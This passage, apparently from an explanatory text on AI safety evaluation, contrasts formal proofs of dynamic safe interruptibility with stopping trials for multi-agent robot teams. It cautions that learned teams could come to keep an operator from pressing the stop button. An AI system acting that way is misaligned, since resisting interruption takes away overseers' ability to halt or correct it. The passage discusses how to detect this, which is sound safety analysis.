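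A proof of the formal property doesn't replace the stopping trials either, because robots that meet the definition can still have a fallback that blocks a crossing. The teams that Mguni and colleagues trained don't meet the definition, but they collide less when a teammate malfunctions because they learned from its malfunctions. Dynamic safe interruptibility is meant to prevent that kind of learning. An assessor who ran only the stopping trials would prefer those teams and might not notice that they could also learn to keep an operator from pressing the button.
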